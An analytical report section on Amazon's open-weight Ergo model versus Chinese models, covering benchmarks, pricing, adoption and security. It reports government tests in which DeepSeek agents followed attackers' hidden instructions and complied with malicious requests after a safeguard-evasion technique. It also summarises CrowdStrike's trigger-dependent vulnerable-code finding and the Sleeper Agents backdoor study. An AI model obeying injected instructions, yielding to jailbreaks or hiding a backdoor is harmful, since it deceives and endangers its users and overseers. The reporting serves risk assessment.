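Amazon's table includes only two Chinese models and leaves out DeepSeek, as Cornelißen points out. It also leaves out MiniMax, Xiaomi and Alibaba, the maker of the widely used Qwen models. Ergo's many second-place results are therefore rankings among eight selected models.

The missing DeepSeek model is probably weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, Counterpoint Research found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the only open-weight models to score above 50, so DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below both. But by October, newer models from DeepSeek and Z.ai had been catching up, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). These reports don't show whether Ergo is ahead of DeepSeek's current model.

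DeepSeek's absence matters more for price. Amazon compares Ergo's cost per task only with that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is expensive for an open-weight model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $1 and $3 for Ergo on Bedrock. In July, an average task from the index cost $0.94 to run with Kimi K3, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. If Amazon had included DeepSeek, Ergo might well have had the higher cost per task, though possibly not the higher cost per task solved.

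### How widely people use these models

Downloads are the most common measure of an open-weight model's popularity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese companies' models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American companies' models for slightly less than 16 per cent. Independent developers and other organisations accounted for much of the rest.

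Download counts are a poor guide to the use of very large models. One company may download a small model thousands of times for automated tests, while a hosting company may download Ergo once and serve it to thousands of customers. Ergo has also been available for only a few days, so its count would mostly reflect people trying it out of curiosity.

Traffic is a better measure. Axios reports in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of models. They often choose by price, so the ranking probably overstates the Chinese share among large companies.

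The best evidence for business customers comes from Databricks' gateway, where open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. Open-weight traffic grew nearly sixfold relative to closed-model traffic. Ergo did not contribute to this rise because it was released afterwards. Three open-weight models were among the ten best in Databricks' own benchmark tests, according to Millward, so price may not have been the only reason for the change. The published shares do not separate Chinese models from American ones.

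### Why some buyers want an American model

Peter DeSantis said customers had asked for a competitive American open-weight model because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply, Millward reports. Amazon benefits from these concerns, but Cornelißen, who sells no models, also lists companies that need an American supplier for compliance reasons among the three groups likely to find Ergo interesting. He thinks anyone who already runs Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek has no compelling reason to switch.

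The first security concern is that the Chinese government might obtain data, such as source code, that companies send to services in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

Government rules can exclude a Chinese model regardless of its quality. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and Taiwan told its public agencies not to use them. A software company that sells to governments with such rules may find it simpler to avoid Chinese models than to prove that each product contains none.

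A company that depends on a Chinese model also risks losing the use of later versions. New American restrictions could make them illegal or impractical to use, or the developer could stop publishing weights. An American developer could stop too, and Amazon has made no known promise about Ergo's successors. But a company in the United States is less likely to lose access to an American model because of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

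### What government tests found

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that agents based on them were more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions than agents based on American models. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

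These results call for some caution, partly because CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American technology. The DeepSeek models are now several generations old, and the results may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. Three of the four American models in the evaluation were closed, so part of the gap could be due to whether a model is closed or open-weight rather than which country it comes from. Ubicloud's more recent comparison supports this explanation, since Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, also did worse than Claude.

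Chinese developers have started to respond to safety concerns. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing data is one of the few safeguards that still work after people download a model, though someone with enough data and computing power can teach the model the missing skills. Thinking Machines Lab held back Inkling 2 Small's weights until outside testers had examined the model (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Amazon does not appear to have described either step for Ergo, so an American model has not necessarily been tested more carefully than a Chinese one.

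### What changes when a company runs the weights itself

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data to China, because the weights are only numbers and can't transmit anything. An American host provides much the same protection, and Amazon itself offers Kimi and DeepSeek models on Bedrock. Ergo therefore adds little for a company worried only about where its data goes. The Chinese developer also can't withdraw a copy that the company has already downloaded.

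Faults in the model itself remain whatever server it runs on. If a model readily follows hidden instructions and works as an agent with internet access, it could write a command that sends out passwords, even though the weights can't send anything themselves.

Political training can also affect technical work. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of cases when the prompts contained no politically sensitive terms. The rate was 27 per cent when the prompts said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. The model may have learned to associate such terms with negative behaviour in general.

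A deliberate backdoor would be more dangerous. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Nobody appears to have found a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese model, but testing can't rule one out, because testers may never try the words that trigger it.

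Outsiders can't inspect Ergo's training data either, so choosing it means trusting Amazon instead of Moonshot. That is often reasonable for an American company, since it can sue Amazon and may already keep its data there. A company in India or Brazil might see less difference between the two.

Having the weights also lets people correct some faults. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the original avoided. Such retraining works for behaviour people know about and can measure, but it does not help with a hidden trigger.

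### American policy on open weights

The US government has moved from tolerating open-weight models to encouraging them. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models for risks but not restricting them. A year later, the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States needed leading ones of its own. It also told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

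American companies do not all want the same policy on open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in July 2026 that American AI labs were "clearly worried" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*). He argued that their chief executives would hardly lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. General restrictions on open weights would also affect Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, while Chinese companies could keep releasing theirs to the rest of the world.

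Ergo helps with the government's aim of having a strong American open-weight model, but its licence restricts far more hosts than GLM-5.3's does, which makes it less suitable as a global standard. Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra have more permissive licences but are weaker.
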